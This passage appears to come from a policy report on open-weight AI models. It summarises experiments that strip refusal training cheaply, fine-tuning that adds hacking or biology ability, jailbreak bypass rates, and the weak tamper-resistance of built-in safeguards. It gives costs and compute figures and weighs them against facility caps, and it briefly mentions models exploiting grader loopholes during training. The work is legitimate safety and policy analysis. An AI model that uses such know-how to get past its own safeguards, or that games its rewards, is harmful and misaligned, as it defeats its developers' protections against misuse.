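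The early record is weak evidence for or against misuse, because three months is a short time to look for a wave of fraud, and nobody can watch what people do with a model on their own computers. The Decoder had asked in March whether anyone would be able to detect such misuse at all.

The LLaMA leak is a weak guide to what would follow a leak today, because LLaMA could do so little. The largest version solved 10.6 percent of a set of school mathematics problems and wrote a working program on the first attempt for 23.7 percent of a set of simple exercises. It could not have been much help to a serious attacker, however freely it circulated. Kimi K3.1 Pro, by comparison, solves most of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws.

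Better security at Meta would not have kept models like LLaMA out of circulation for long. Touvron and colleagues trained it only on publicly available text and described the mix of sources in their paper. Within months, another group made Open-LLaMA, an open reproduction trained on a public dataset that imitated LLaMA's.

### Meta's later releases

Meta responded to the episode by making its models more widely available. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use, and this time it published versions already trained for conversation. It continued to publish weights through Llama 4 in April 2025.

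A year later Meta changed course, and it did not release the weights of its first Muse Spark model, which came out in April 2026. Since then it has decided model by model whether to release weights. In August it released those of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a home computer with one graphics chip (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). In early September it still planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 but had not decided about the more capable 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

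Meta published *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* on 15 October 2026. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active, and anyone can download it from several public sites. In 2023 volunteers needed about a week to get LLaMA running on a laptop. Meta did the equivalent work itself for Muse Spark Open, which ran on two desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory on the day of its release.

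The company gave the open version extra safety training and reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It also judged that the model met the company's release thresholds, though it had not yet published the full evaluation report. On the same page, it recommends software for fine-tuning the model.

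## Experiments on removing refusals

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. Unlike LLaMA, its chat version had received extensive refusal training, so researchers could now measure how much work it takes to undo such training once outsiders have the weights.

### From $200 to a few dollars

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they had almost eliminated refusals from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with one chip and less than $200. Meta's version refused 744 of the 783 harmful questions in their main test, and the altered version refused five.

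A year later, in *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed refusals from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 45 minutes on one A100, for under $2.50. The 8-billion-parameter version took five minutes and less than 50 cents. Volkov estimated that this kind of work took hundreds of chip-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023. Newer methods were already cutting the time further, and Volkov expected the cost to fall by another factor of two to ten in 2025.

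The models in both experiments were far weaker than today's, and they were small enough to fit on a single chip when compressed, whereas Kimi K3 needs eighteen H100s just to hold its weights. Memory requirements have grown much more than the computing needed to process each token. The Llama models use all 70 billion of their parameters for every token. GLM-5.2 uses only 40 billion, so it takes less computing than Llama 3 to process the same amount of text, while Kimi K3 takes about one and a half times as much as Llama 3. The extra expense in 2026 comes mostly from renting enough chips to load the model.

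*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) provides some direct evidence on larger models. The study began with Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and then applied one procedure to 24 models from ten developers, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. It used about 600 chip-hours in total on one server with eight H200s, or a little over three days of the server's time. That averages 25 chip-hours per model, almost the same as Alpaca took, though on much faster chips. At $5 per chip-hour, the whole study would have cost $3,000.

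The largest models must have taken more than the average, and the total seems to include testing the models as well as altering them. The three researchers also studied which properties of a model make selective removal possible, so it may not have worked equally well on all 24. Their paper came out in early July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which is nearly three times as large as the largest model they tried.

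Removing refusals may hardly be necessary for another recent model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, because attackers who can easily bypass refusals have little reason to pay to remove them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts in simulated tests. The same attacks all failed against safeguarded Claude models, but the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu, so they are not neutral judges of the comparison. Their figures measure how easily someone can bypass the safeguards, not the cost of training them out.

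### Willingness and knowledge

Forty-five minutes of work can greatly change the behaviour of a model that took months to train. The usual explanation is that refusal training changes the model's responses but leaves its knowledge almost untouched. It teaches the model to recognise and decline certain requests, but does nothing to make it forget the chemistry it learned in pre-training, which it still needs to answer legitimate questions.

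Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested this explanation in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They measured models' knowledge and compliance separately, before and after removing their safeguards. The main results are for five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

To test knowledge, the researchers used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover subjects that someone building a weapon or planning a cyberattack would need to understand. The researchers took whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so they could test even a model that would have refused to reply. To test compliance, they had one AI model generate openly dangerous requests in the same three fields and a second discard any that were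 harmless. Another AI model then judged whether each reply to the remaining 1,111 requests complied.

Removing the safeguards barely changed the models' knowledge scores. On biology, the smallest model answered about 55 percent of the questions correctly and the largest about 85 percent, with or without safeguards. But most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 percent of the dangerous requests, while the altered models complied with up to 95 percent.

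This is good evidence for the explanation. If refusal training had erased knowledge, the original models should have scored worse than the altered ones on the multiple-choice test, and they didn't. Lermen and colleagues got a similar result in 2023, when the altered Llama 2 scored 63 percent on a general knowledge test and the original scored 62 percent.

Removing refusals therefore can't give a model abilities it never had. If a model knows little virology, removing its refusals makes it comply with virology requests but doesn't add to its knowledge of the subject.

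### Why the gap grows with size

Dombrowski and colleagues combined their two measures into a rough score:

effective dangerous capability = share of knowledge questions answered correctly × share of dangerous requests complied with

The safety gap is the difference in this score before and after refusals are removed. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 regardless of size because they refused nearly everything. Larger altered models scored higher, so the gap widened with size. A second family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, showed the same pattern.

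Suppose removal raised compliance to 95 percent in both the smallest and the largest Llama. Multiplying accuracy by compliance, the small model would score 0.55 × 0.95, or about 0.52, and the large one 0.85 × 0.95, or about 0.81. These scores understate the difference in knowledge, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. After correcting for guesses, the small model knows about 40 percent of the answers and the large one about 80 percent, so removing refusals would unlock roughly twice as much knowledge in the large model.

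Testing only the versions that Meta released would not have revealed this, because they all looked about equally safe except the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied more often even with its safeguards in place. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore argue that developers should also test their models with the safeguards removed. In 2025 they found nothing in the public documents of Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek to suggest that those companies did so.

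The study has limits, most of which its authors point out. It covers two families of models with fairly ordinary safeguards and includes little on safeguards designed to survive further training. The score also relies on the assumption that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones in the same field. If the model is worse at the dangerous ones, the score is too high.

### A benchmark for terrorist misuse

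In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists exploiting technology, published the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Two of the open-weight models were versions that third parties had stripped of their refusals and put online, and they were tested alongside their standard counterparts. One complied with 89 percent of the requests and the other with 100 percent. Each model gave only about ninety responses on average, so the difference between those two figures means little, but both are far above the rate for the whole sample.

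The models with their safeguards intact did not reliably refuse either. Across the whole sample, 57 percent of responses were full refusals. In another 15 percent, the model warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway. The models complied with 17 percent of requests that stated a harmful intention and 42 percent of those that mentioned research, although the technical content was the same. They refused around four in five requests about explosives but complied with about two thirds of those about operational security and planning.

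These results differ from those of the Safety Gap study, where most intact models complied with fewer than one dangerous request in twenty. The two studies used different requests, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, how much someone gains by removing refusals evidently depends on how reliably the model refused before. The gain would be large for requests about explosives, but much smaller for requests about planning and operational security, because the standard models already comply with those most of the time.

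The pilot underestimates how often the standard models would comply with harmful requests in practice, because the testers asked each question once and never tried again after a refusal. It also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has catalogued. Closed models did not always do well. The two safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi.

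### Lost quality and wrong answers

Removing a model's safeguards can make its answers worse. In the Safety Gap study, one removal method lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points. The loss didn't show up in the multiple-choice scores, so the steady test results in other studies are weaker evidence than they seem that altered models keep their quality. But the loss shrank as the models got larger, and a different method caused hardly any, so a careful attacker can probably avoid most of it.

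A small loss of accuracy might matter more on long tasks, which these short-question tests don't cover. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a fifty-step task without error about 60 percent of the time. If an alteration lowers that to 97 percent per step, the model will finish without error about 22 percent of the time. A loss too small to notice on short questions could therefore make a model much less useful for tasks like network intrusion, where a single mistake can end the attempt.

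A high compliance rate also does not mean that a model is competent. Volkov warns that the standard measure records whether a model attempted to reply, so a model could score highly while producing gibberish. A model with a compliance rate of 95 or 100 percent might give excellent instructions or confidently make them up.

Tech Against Terrorism tried to address this by comparing the responses with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time. It judged that about a third of all responses gave real help beyond that. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one response that went further than public sources, and nine gave content that the graders considered technically accurate and usable. These judgements are better evidence of danger than a compliance rate, but they only assess the text, and nobody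 in these studies tested whether a person could use it to carry out the task.

### Closed models offered for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also remove refusals from some closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, concludes that restricting open releases would not fix this weakness, because any model offered for fine-tuning has it.

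He is right about the weakness. But a company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect what customers submit, test the resulting model before letting anyone use it, shut the model down later, or stop offering the service. Someone who has downloaded a model can fine-tune it on a private machine, where, as AISI notes, nobody else can monitor the work. So the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment is a good argument for policing fine-tuning services, but a weaker one for treating open and closed models alike.

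Lermen and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues both cite findings that fine-tuning for harmless purposes can also weaken a model's safety training. A business that adapts an open-weight model to its own work may therefore unintentionally end up with one that refuses less. Even if regulators could see every small training run, they would have trouble telling the malicious ones from the careless ones.

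### Why a facility cap doesn't reach this step

The strictest proposed cap would allow sixteen H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The 2023 and 2024 experiments each used a single chip. Dombrowski and colleagues had eight H100s, which was enough even for the 405-billion-parameter Llama after compression. The eight H200s used for trillion-parameter models also count as eight H100-equivalents, half the limit. Even Kimi K3, once compressed, fits in the memory of sixteen H200s, the most the cap would allow.

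Lowering the cap wouldn't help much. A limit of seven chips would rule out the server used for the trillion-parameter models, but people could make up for the missing chip by using ordinary server memory and waiting longer. A cap would have to forbid owning even one chip to cover the Llama experiments.

Rules based on the amount of computing face the same problem. The European Commission uses 10²³ FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose under the EU's AI Act, and the Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. Gomes points out that removing safeguards takes far too little computing to reach either threshold. An A100 running at full rated speed for 45 minutes performs about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the lower threshold. Even the 600 chip-hours spent on all 24 models come to at most about 2 percent of it.

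People who want a stripped model do not all have to make one themselves. Volkov notes that the changes to Llama 3 fit in a file of under 100 megabytes, which anyone can add to their own copy of the model, and complete stripped models already circulate online. Even if a cap somehow made removal harder, it would therefore have to stop every group still able to do it, since the first to succeed could give the result to everyone else.

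## Experiments on adding dangerous ability by further training

Removing refusals gives users access to what a model already knows. It is harder to find out whether more training can make a model better at harmful work than it was on release, and how much that would cost, because someone has to make a serious attempt. OpenAI made one in the summer of 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, and the model improved little. A year later, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) improved an already released model a great deal with more post-training, though it was building a product rather than running an experiment.

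### The attacker OpenAI assumed

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that a determined attacker would modify the released model. They therefore trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They kept the resulting models private.

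OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars. This attacker could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The budget is an assumption about the attacker, not a record of what OpenAI spent. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI left estimates of the actual cost for later.

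At $5 per chip-hour, an assumed seven-figure budget buys between 200,000 and two million chip-hours. The original training of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, so the budget would cover between about a tenth and nearly all of that. At the upper end, the attacker mainly lacks expertise and the trial runs that come before a final one.

The study covered biology and hacking. OpenAI also tracks whether its models could speed up AI research, but Wallace and colleagues left that out because gpt-oss was far from the danger level, which OpenAI calls "High", and a little more training seemed unlikely to bring it there. In biology, a model reaches High when it can give a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

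For comparison, the researchers used three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and one closed model, OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged below High. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse.

### Biology: mostly refusals and browsing

Wallace and colleagues ran four tests on gpt-oss at each stage, so the scores show roughly what each change contributed. The first test has multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how that specialists pick up in a laboratory. The second requires long written answers about biological threats. In the other two, the model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. One of these uses published procedures, and the other uses procedures that experts wrote for the study and that cannot be found online.

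| Percent correct | Practical know-how | Long threat questions | Published procedures | Unpublished procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Web browsing added | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Extra biology training added | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| Best of the three open models | 74.6 | 76.8 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
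| o3, no refusals, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Expert benchmark | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The largest change by far was on the long questions, where the score rose from 0 to 62.5. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the rise was not a gain in knowledge. On the other three tests, the released model hardly ever refused, and removing its refusals made little difference.

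Browsing then added about four points on average across the four tests, and the extra biology training added about two more. These gains can't be fully separated, because the biology training also included practice at browsing. The confidence intervals on some tests are also several points wide, so a gain of one or two points on any single test may be noise. Still, browsing seems to have helped more than the biology training did, and it takes no training chips.

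The trained model passed the expert benchmark only on the long questions. On the two tests of faulty procedures it scored well below both the experts and o3, although OpenAI had added training aimed at that weakness. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests, on which the trained model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

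An attacker might also try to teach the model what its developer had left out. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's original training. Its closed model o4-mini, which is similar in general ability, had no such reduction but did no better on biology once both models had stopped refusing. Wallace and colleagues infer that restoring the material might not bring quick gains, but they didn't try it, so they also list it among the things that might. Halving some of the material is a mild cut, so the comparison gives little evidence about the effect of removing a subject altogether.

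### Hacking: almost no gain

For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on a few hundred puzzles from security competitions, in which contestants break into a prepared program to find a hidden piece of text. It then tested the model on professional-level puzzles it had kept out of training. The score rose by less than the margin of error and ended three points below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, where the model had to carry out a whole attack, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss succeeded unaided.

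Removing refusals and adding browsing had both helped in biology, but neither helped with hacking. The released model never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing turned up something useful only 4 percent of the time. The other approaches OpenAI tried raised scores by four points at most.

Repeated attempts would help, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching a copy of some software for flaws could make that many attempts. On a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably expose the attacker.

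The trained model usually failed because it misjudged how long its commands would take, used its tools clumsily, or gave up too soon on approaches that were working, rather than because it didn't know enough about computer security. These problems can affect any long, many-step task. gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning on such tasks before release, and training on a few hundred more puzzles didn't fix these weaknesses.

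### Why OpenAI judged the added risk small

OpenAI had two reasons for releasing the model. First, its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field even after the malicious fine-tuning. Second, on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so releasing another would add little to what attackers could already download. Wallace and colleagues described the "net new harm" as limited in the version of the paper published at a 2026 conference.

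The comparison may even have overstated what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't give the rival models the same browsing and specialist training, which would presumably have raised their scores. But OpenAI may not have got the most out of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training material was fairly small and patchy and that the software around the model was basic.

The comparison is sound for a single release at one moment, because withholding a model achieves little if an attacker can already download an equally capable one. It fails as a rule for every developer because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each new model may exceed the best existing one by three points, the best available model could be thirty points better after ten releases, without any developer having taken a large step.

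The baseline changed while OpenAI was doing the study. At the start, the main open-weight rival was DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the trained gpt-oss generally ahead of it. Then Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and in OpenAI's own follow-up tests they were competitive with the trained gpt-oss. Because of these releases, gpt-oss added less to the risk, though its own abilities hadn't changed. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could carry open-weight models to the High level, so they advise developers to consider absolute danger as well.

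The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the absolute judgement, which outsiders can't check. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for High in biology in advance, but did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval for what METR published, and it could recommend only what OpenAI could do in 14 working days. METR says that the approval requirement changed none of its conclusions.

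METR also points out that the study excluded the case in which a biology company with more money than the assumed attacker retrains the model heavily for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights. Anyone could then start from those weights without the company's budget.

### GLM-5.3: a large gain from post-training alone

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2. Both models have the same base, size and architecture. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu attributes every gain to post-training, so comparing the two versions can indicate how much ability further training can add.

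| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding known flaws in software (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| Exploiting flaws (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Exploits built in two hours, out of 869 tasks (ExploitGym) | 29 | 105 |
| Exploits built in six hours, same tasks | 39 | 130 |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| Hard command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 3.0) | 4.6% | 28.3% |
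| Expert exam questions, with tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 54.7% | 62.5% |

GLM-5.2 was already good at finding flaws, and GLM-5.3 gained only seven points there. Scores more than doubled or tripled on the dangerous next step, turning a flaw into a working break-in. GLM-5.3 still trailed the best closed models by a wide margin. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent on ExploitBench and built 247 exploits in six hours, according to KrASIA.

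These are Zhipu's own results, and part of the improvement may come from GLM-5.3 working longer on each task. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task on a general set of tests, compared with $0.44 for GLM-5.2. But working longer could hardly explain a threefold rise in exploits under a fixed time limit. The new model ranks second and the old one fifth on FrontierSWE, an independent software test, so at least the gain in programming is real.

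Reports of the launch differ on whether Zhipu meant to make its model better at hacking. Zhipu called the cyber ability "emergent", and KrASIA reported that it appeared as the company widened its training in software engineering. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Zhipu had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities. DeepLearning.AI reconciled the two accounts, reporting that Zhipu deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws and that the model's skill at exploiting them then grew further than the company had intended.

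If that is right, a regulator couldn't recognise dangerous post-training by its purpose, because a company that trains a model to program better or to repair the company's own software may also make it better at cyberattacks.

GLM-5.3 would also have failed the comparison OpenAI relied on, because it scored 22 points higher on ExploitBench than Kimi K3, then the leading open-weight model. Zhipu delayed releasing the weights for about two weeks for safety testing and conceded that it couldn't control what people did with them afterwards. Any later developer whose model matches GLM-5.3 can now say that their own model adds nothing new.

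Differences in model size and training may explain why OpenAI's and Zhipu's results appear to conflict. OpenAI trained a fairly small model, with 5.1 billion active parameters, on a narrow set of hacking puzzles, and found that its main weakness was long, many-step work. Zhipu trained a model with 40 billion active parameters on a wide range of such work, and its skill at exploiting software improved along with its programming. Broad practice seems to improve hacking ability more than hacking puzzles do. But this is an inference from only two cases, and the companies' models, tests and amounts of training all differed.

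### The price of unlocking and the price of adding

Volkov removed the refusals of a 70-billion-parameter model for under $2.50. The lowest seven-figure budget, $1 million, is 400,000 times as much. This ratio exaggerates the difference because it compares a measured cost with an assumed ceiling, but it does show that removing refusals and adding dangerous ability are projects of different scales.

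The strictest proposed facility cap, sixteen H100s, would also slow the larger project. Sixteen H100s would take 17 months to supply 200,000 chip-hours and 14 years to supply two million. Even the smaller amount comes to nearly 3 × 10²³ FLOP at 40 percent of peak speed, about three times the amount that the European Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model. Rules based on computing could therefore cover a project of that size.

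Zhipu's model card gives no figure for the computing used to make GLM-5.3, and the two months between versions are little help in estimating it without the size of the cluster. As a hypothetical example, if the post-training took 1 percent as much arithmetic as the final training run of GLM-5, sixteen H100s would need about four months at ordinary training efficiency. They would need a year if the work took three times as long as the rule estimates, as Prime Intellect found for a well-run system. At that slower rate, 10 percent as much arithmetic would take ten years.

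For comparison, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the chip-hours used in a harmless project to train a model for Indian languages. Supervised fine-tuning took about 17,205 hours on H200 chips, and the final reinforcement learning run took 763. Together they would occupy sixteen H200s for about seven weeks and cost about $90,000 at $5 per chip-hour. These figures leave out tests, retries and discarded runs, so the real total was higher. They also don't answer the much larger question of how much dangerous ability the same amount of training would add.

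Gomes calls removing safeguards the most dangerous modification. OpenAI's biology results fit that claim, since removing refusals changed them more than everything else combined. But the claim looks wrong for hacking, because gpt-oss had no refusals to remove in OpenAI's hacking tests, whereas post-training more than tripled the number of exploits Zhipu's model could build.

### Cheap gains in hacking

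Some gains cost far less than a million dollars. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker had eight H100-hours of computing, worth about $40, and no outside help. Within that budget, they raised a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model's score on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40 percent relative to its starting score. The puzzles came from a competition for high school students, and the final test had only 36 of them. The budget also covered repeated attempts and changes to the software around the model, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

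Wei and colleagues explain that hacking suits this kind of cheap improvement because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked, and can practise on a private copy of the target as often as necessary. The model can therefore learn from its own successes without a human expert to mark its attempts. In biology, the only sure way to check an answer about a laboratory procedure is to carry the procedure out. That may be one reason why OpenAI had to rely on material prepared by experts, which Wallace and colleagues think would be beyond most novices.

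Better software around a model can also replace some training. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) tested open-weight models working in parallel on the same 869 tasks as in Zhipu's ExploitGym results. It measured

exploits per $1,000 = (1,000 ÷ average cost per task in dollars) × share of tasks solved.

GPT-5.5, a closed model and the best of the comparison systems, scored 4.19, while the two open-weight versions scored about 19 and 9. Low prices for open-weight models probably explain part of that lead, and the comparison left out systems with no published costs. Still, an attacker on a fixed budget cares about the number of successful exploits, and can raise it without training anything.

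### Whether a small group could repeat it

Anyone who starts from GLM-5.2 inherits training on agent tasks as well as general knowledge. *GLM-5* reports that Zhipu trained an earlier version of the model on long agent tasks before post-training began. To build on that, a newcomer needs good training material as well as chips.

That material seems to be the scarcer resource. In its launch post, quoted by Constellation Research, Zhipu described its new training tasks as closer to "real units of expert work" than to programming drills. Some would take a senior engineer several days and require access to computing clusters and internal documents. Zhipu needed more of these practice environments than its developers could build, so it had AI agents build many of them. It also had to make sure that the automatic graders accepted correct solutions and rejected unfinished ones, and that the model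 wasn't exploiting loopholes to earn rewards.

*Feyospace-v1* (Li and colleagues, 2026) is the best evidence that a small group can increase a model's dangerous abilities through further training. The team of seven post-trained three open-weight models with between 27 and 122 billion parameters. The models' scores on CyberGym rose by an average of 24 percent, and the best reached 63 percent, which put it tenth on the public ranking at the start of September. Li and colleagues name practice environments, reliable examples and access to stronger models as the main limits on such work, ahead of model size. They also report severe shortages of money, but do not say how much they spent in total.

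Their result falls well short of Zhipu's. All three models are much smaller than GLM-5.3, and even the best scored 14 points below the unmodified GLM-5.2 on the same test. An attacker would have done better to download GLM-5.2. The score is also weaker evidence of the ability to build exploits, because CyberGym measures finding flaws. The team did show that seven people can carry out such a project from beginning to end.

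AI may make it easier to get the practice material and skill that further training requires. *CyberForge* (2026) generated practice tasks for security agents using a model that ran on two H100s, well within any proposed cap. On PostTrainBench, where an AI agent post-trains other models, GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 percent. Agents at this level are freely available and improving, though they don't replace a team of specialists.

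The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many people have neither the skill nor the motive even to remove a model's safeguards. Far fewer people could run a project like Zhipu's than could remove safeguards, but they no longer need to run one to get the abilities GLM-5.3 already has, because Zhipu has published the weights. The model card listed 410,074 downloads in one month. Repeating the company's post-training would matter only to someone who wanted to go beyond it.

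## Experiments with safeguards built into the weights

Anyone can undo ordinary refusal training for a few dollars, so researchers have looked for protections that are harder to train away. Some researchers train the finished model to resist later changes, while others keep dangerous material out of the training data. If either approach forced attackers to use a large cluster, a facility cap would start to protect open-weight models too.

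### Steps, tokens and chip-hours

Tamper resistance is the amount of further training that a safeguard survives. Researchers usually measure it in steps or tokens. In each step, the computer processes a batch of text and then updates the weights. Batch sizes vary, so a thousand steps in one study may cover many times as much text as a thousand steps in another. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, computing and effort as measures in use, but none has become standard.

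Tokens are the easiest to convert into chip time, using the rule of 6 operations per active parameter per token and again assuming 40 percent of peak speed. Suppose a safeguard on GLM-5.2 survived 500 steps of 30,000 tokens each. Sixteen H100s would process those 15 million tokens in under ten minutes. To delay an attacker with sixteen H100s by a month, the safeguard would have to survive about 70 billion tokens.

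### Training a model to resist changes

Developers have tried several ways of hardening a finished model. In one, they simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. In another, they scramble the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. In a third group of methods, known as unlearning, they try to erase knowledge from the model.

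Developers of these methods tend to report much better results than outside testers do. Casper and colleagues found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, while the most that outside testers have confirmed is resistance to several hundred training steps. One step can include many examples, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But outside testers have undone many of these safeguards, including some designed to resist tampering, within dozens of steps.

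In *TamperBench*, the widest comparison so far, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found similar results. They attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had built-in defences. For each model, they searched for the most effective version of each of nine kinds of attack, counting only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They then graded how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model, defended or not, scored above 0.74 after the attack that worked best on it.

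One of the five defences did lower the worst score, from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, the model with that defence scored only 18 percent on the general knowledge test, compared with 45 percent for the undefended version, so few people would choose to download it.

Hossain and colleagues also themselves applied seven published defences to three models. Most made almost no difference to the results of a full-strength attack. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' general knowledge scores to below 10 percent, and the models still answered harmful requests after the attacks.

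Early results may have been optimistic partly because some defences were designed for weaker attackers. When the researchers tuned one defence against a deliberately weakened attack, it cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but the same defence failed against the strong attack. A few preliminary runs on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave no sign that larger models are harder to tamper with.

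These experiments tested whether a model can be made to keep refusing, but did not include models that never had the dangerous knowledge.

### Leaving the subject out of training

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AISI and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed text on biology that might help someone make a biological weapon.

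A program first searched every document for specialist terms from a list. About 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage contained enough of these terms to be flagged. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, including many about harmless biology. A less strict version, used for the last stage of training, passed flagged documents to a small AI classifier and kept those it classified as safe.

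The classifier used 0.83 percent as much arithmetic as training the model. Filtering took a larger share of chip time. It occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is about 18 percent of the roughly 16,000 that training one of the models would take by the rule. Many of the H100s were probably idle, because the keyword search runs on ordinary processors. The computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so it would be a smaller share of the total for a larger model.

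The team tested what the models knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions, but found that always choosing the longest answer would get 46 percent of them right. It therefore dropped the questions that other AI models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version in which the model rates each possible answer separately, without seeing the others.

On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than chance, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for answering such questions. The team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

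The researchers then attacked the models with 10,000 steps of training on text about the missing subjects, or about 305 million tokens. By the team's estimate, the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by post-training methods. Harmless fine-tuning on unrelated text also didn't restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly wore down the post-training protections. The test ended at 305 million tokens, so it doesn't show how much training would restore the knowledge.

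The team also tried adding false information about the removed subjects to the training data. This didn't help, and it often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that biology text, even when false, made the models familiar enough with the field to guess better.

### What 305 million tokens costs an attacker

The attack used little compute in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues put it at about 17 hours on two H200s, or at most 34 chip-hours per run, which would cost $170 at $5 per chip-hour. The next table uses the rule to estimate how long the same amount of training would take on larger models, although nobody has published filtered versions of them.

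| Model | Active parameters | 305 million tokens on one H100 | On sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *Deep Ignorance* models | 6.9 billion | 9 hours | 33 minutes |
| GLM-5.2 | 40 billion | 51 hours | 3 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 5½ days | 8 hours |

The times include only arithmetic, since one H100 can't hold either of the larger models in memory. Even so, the strictest proposed cap would delay this attack by less than a working day. A safeguard on GLM-5.2 would have to withstand more than 200 times as much training for sixteen H100s to need a month to break it.

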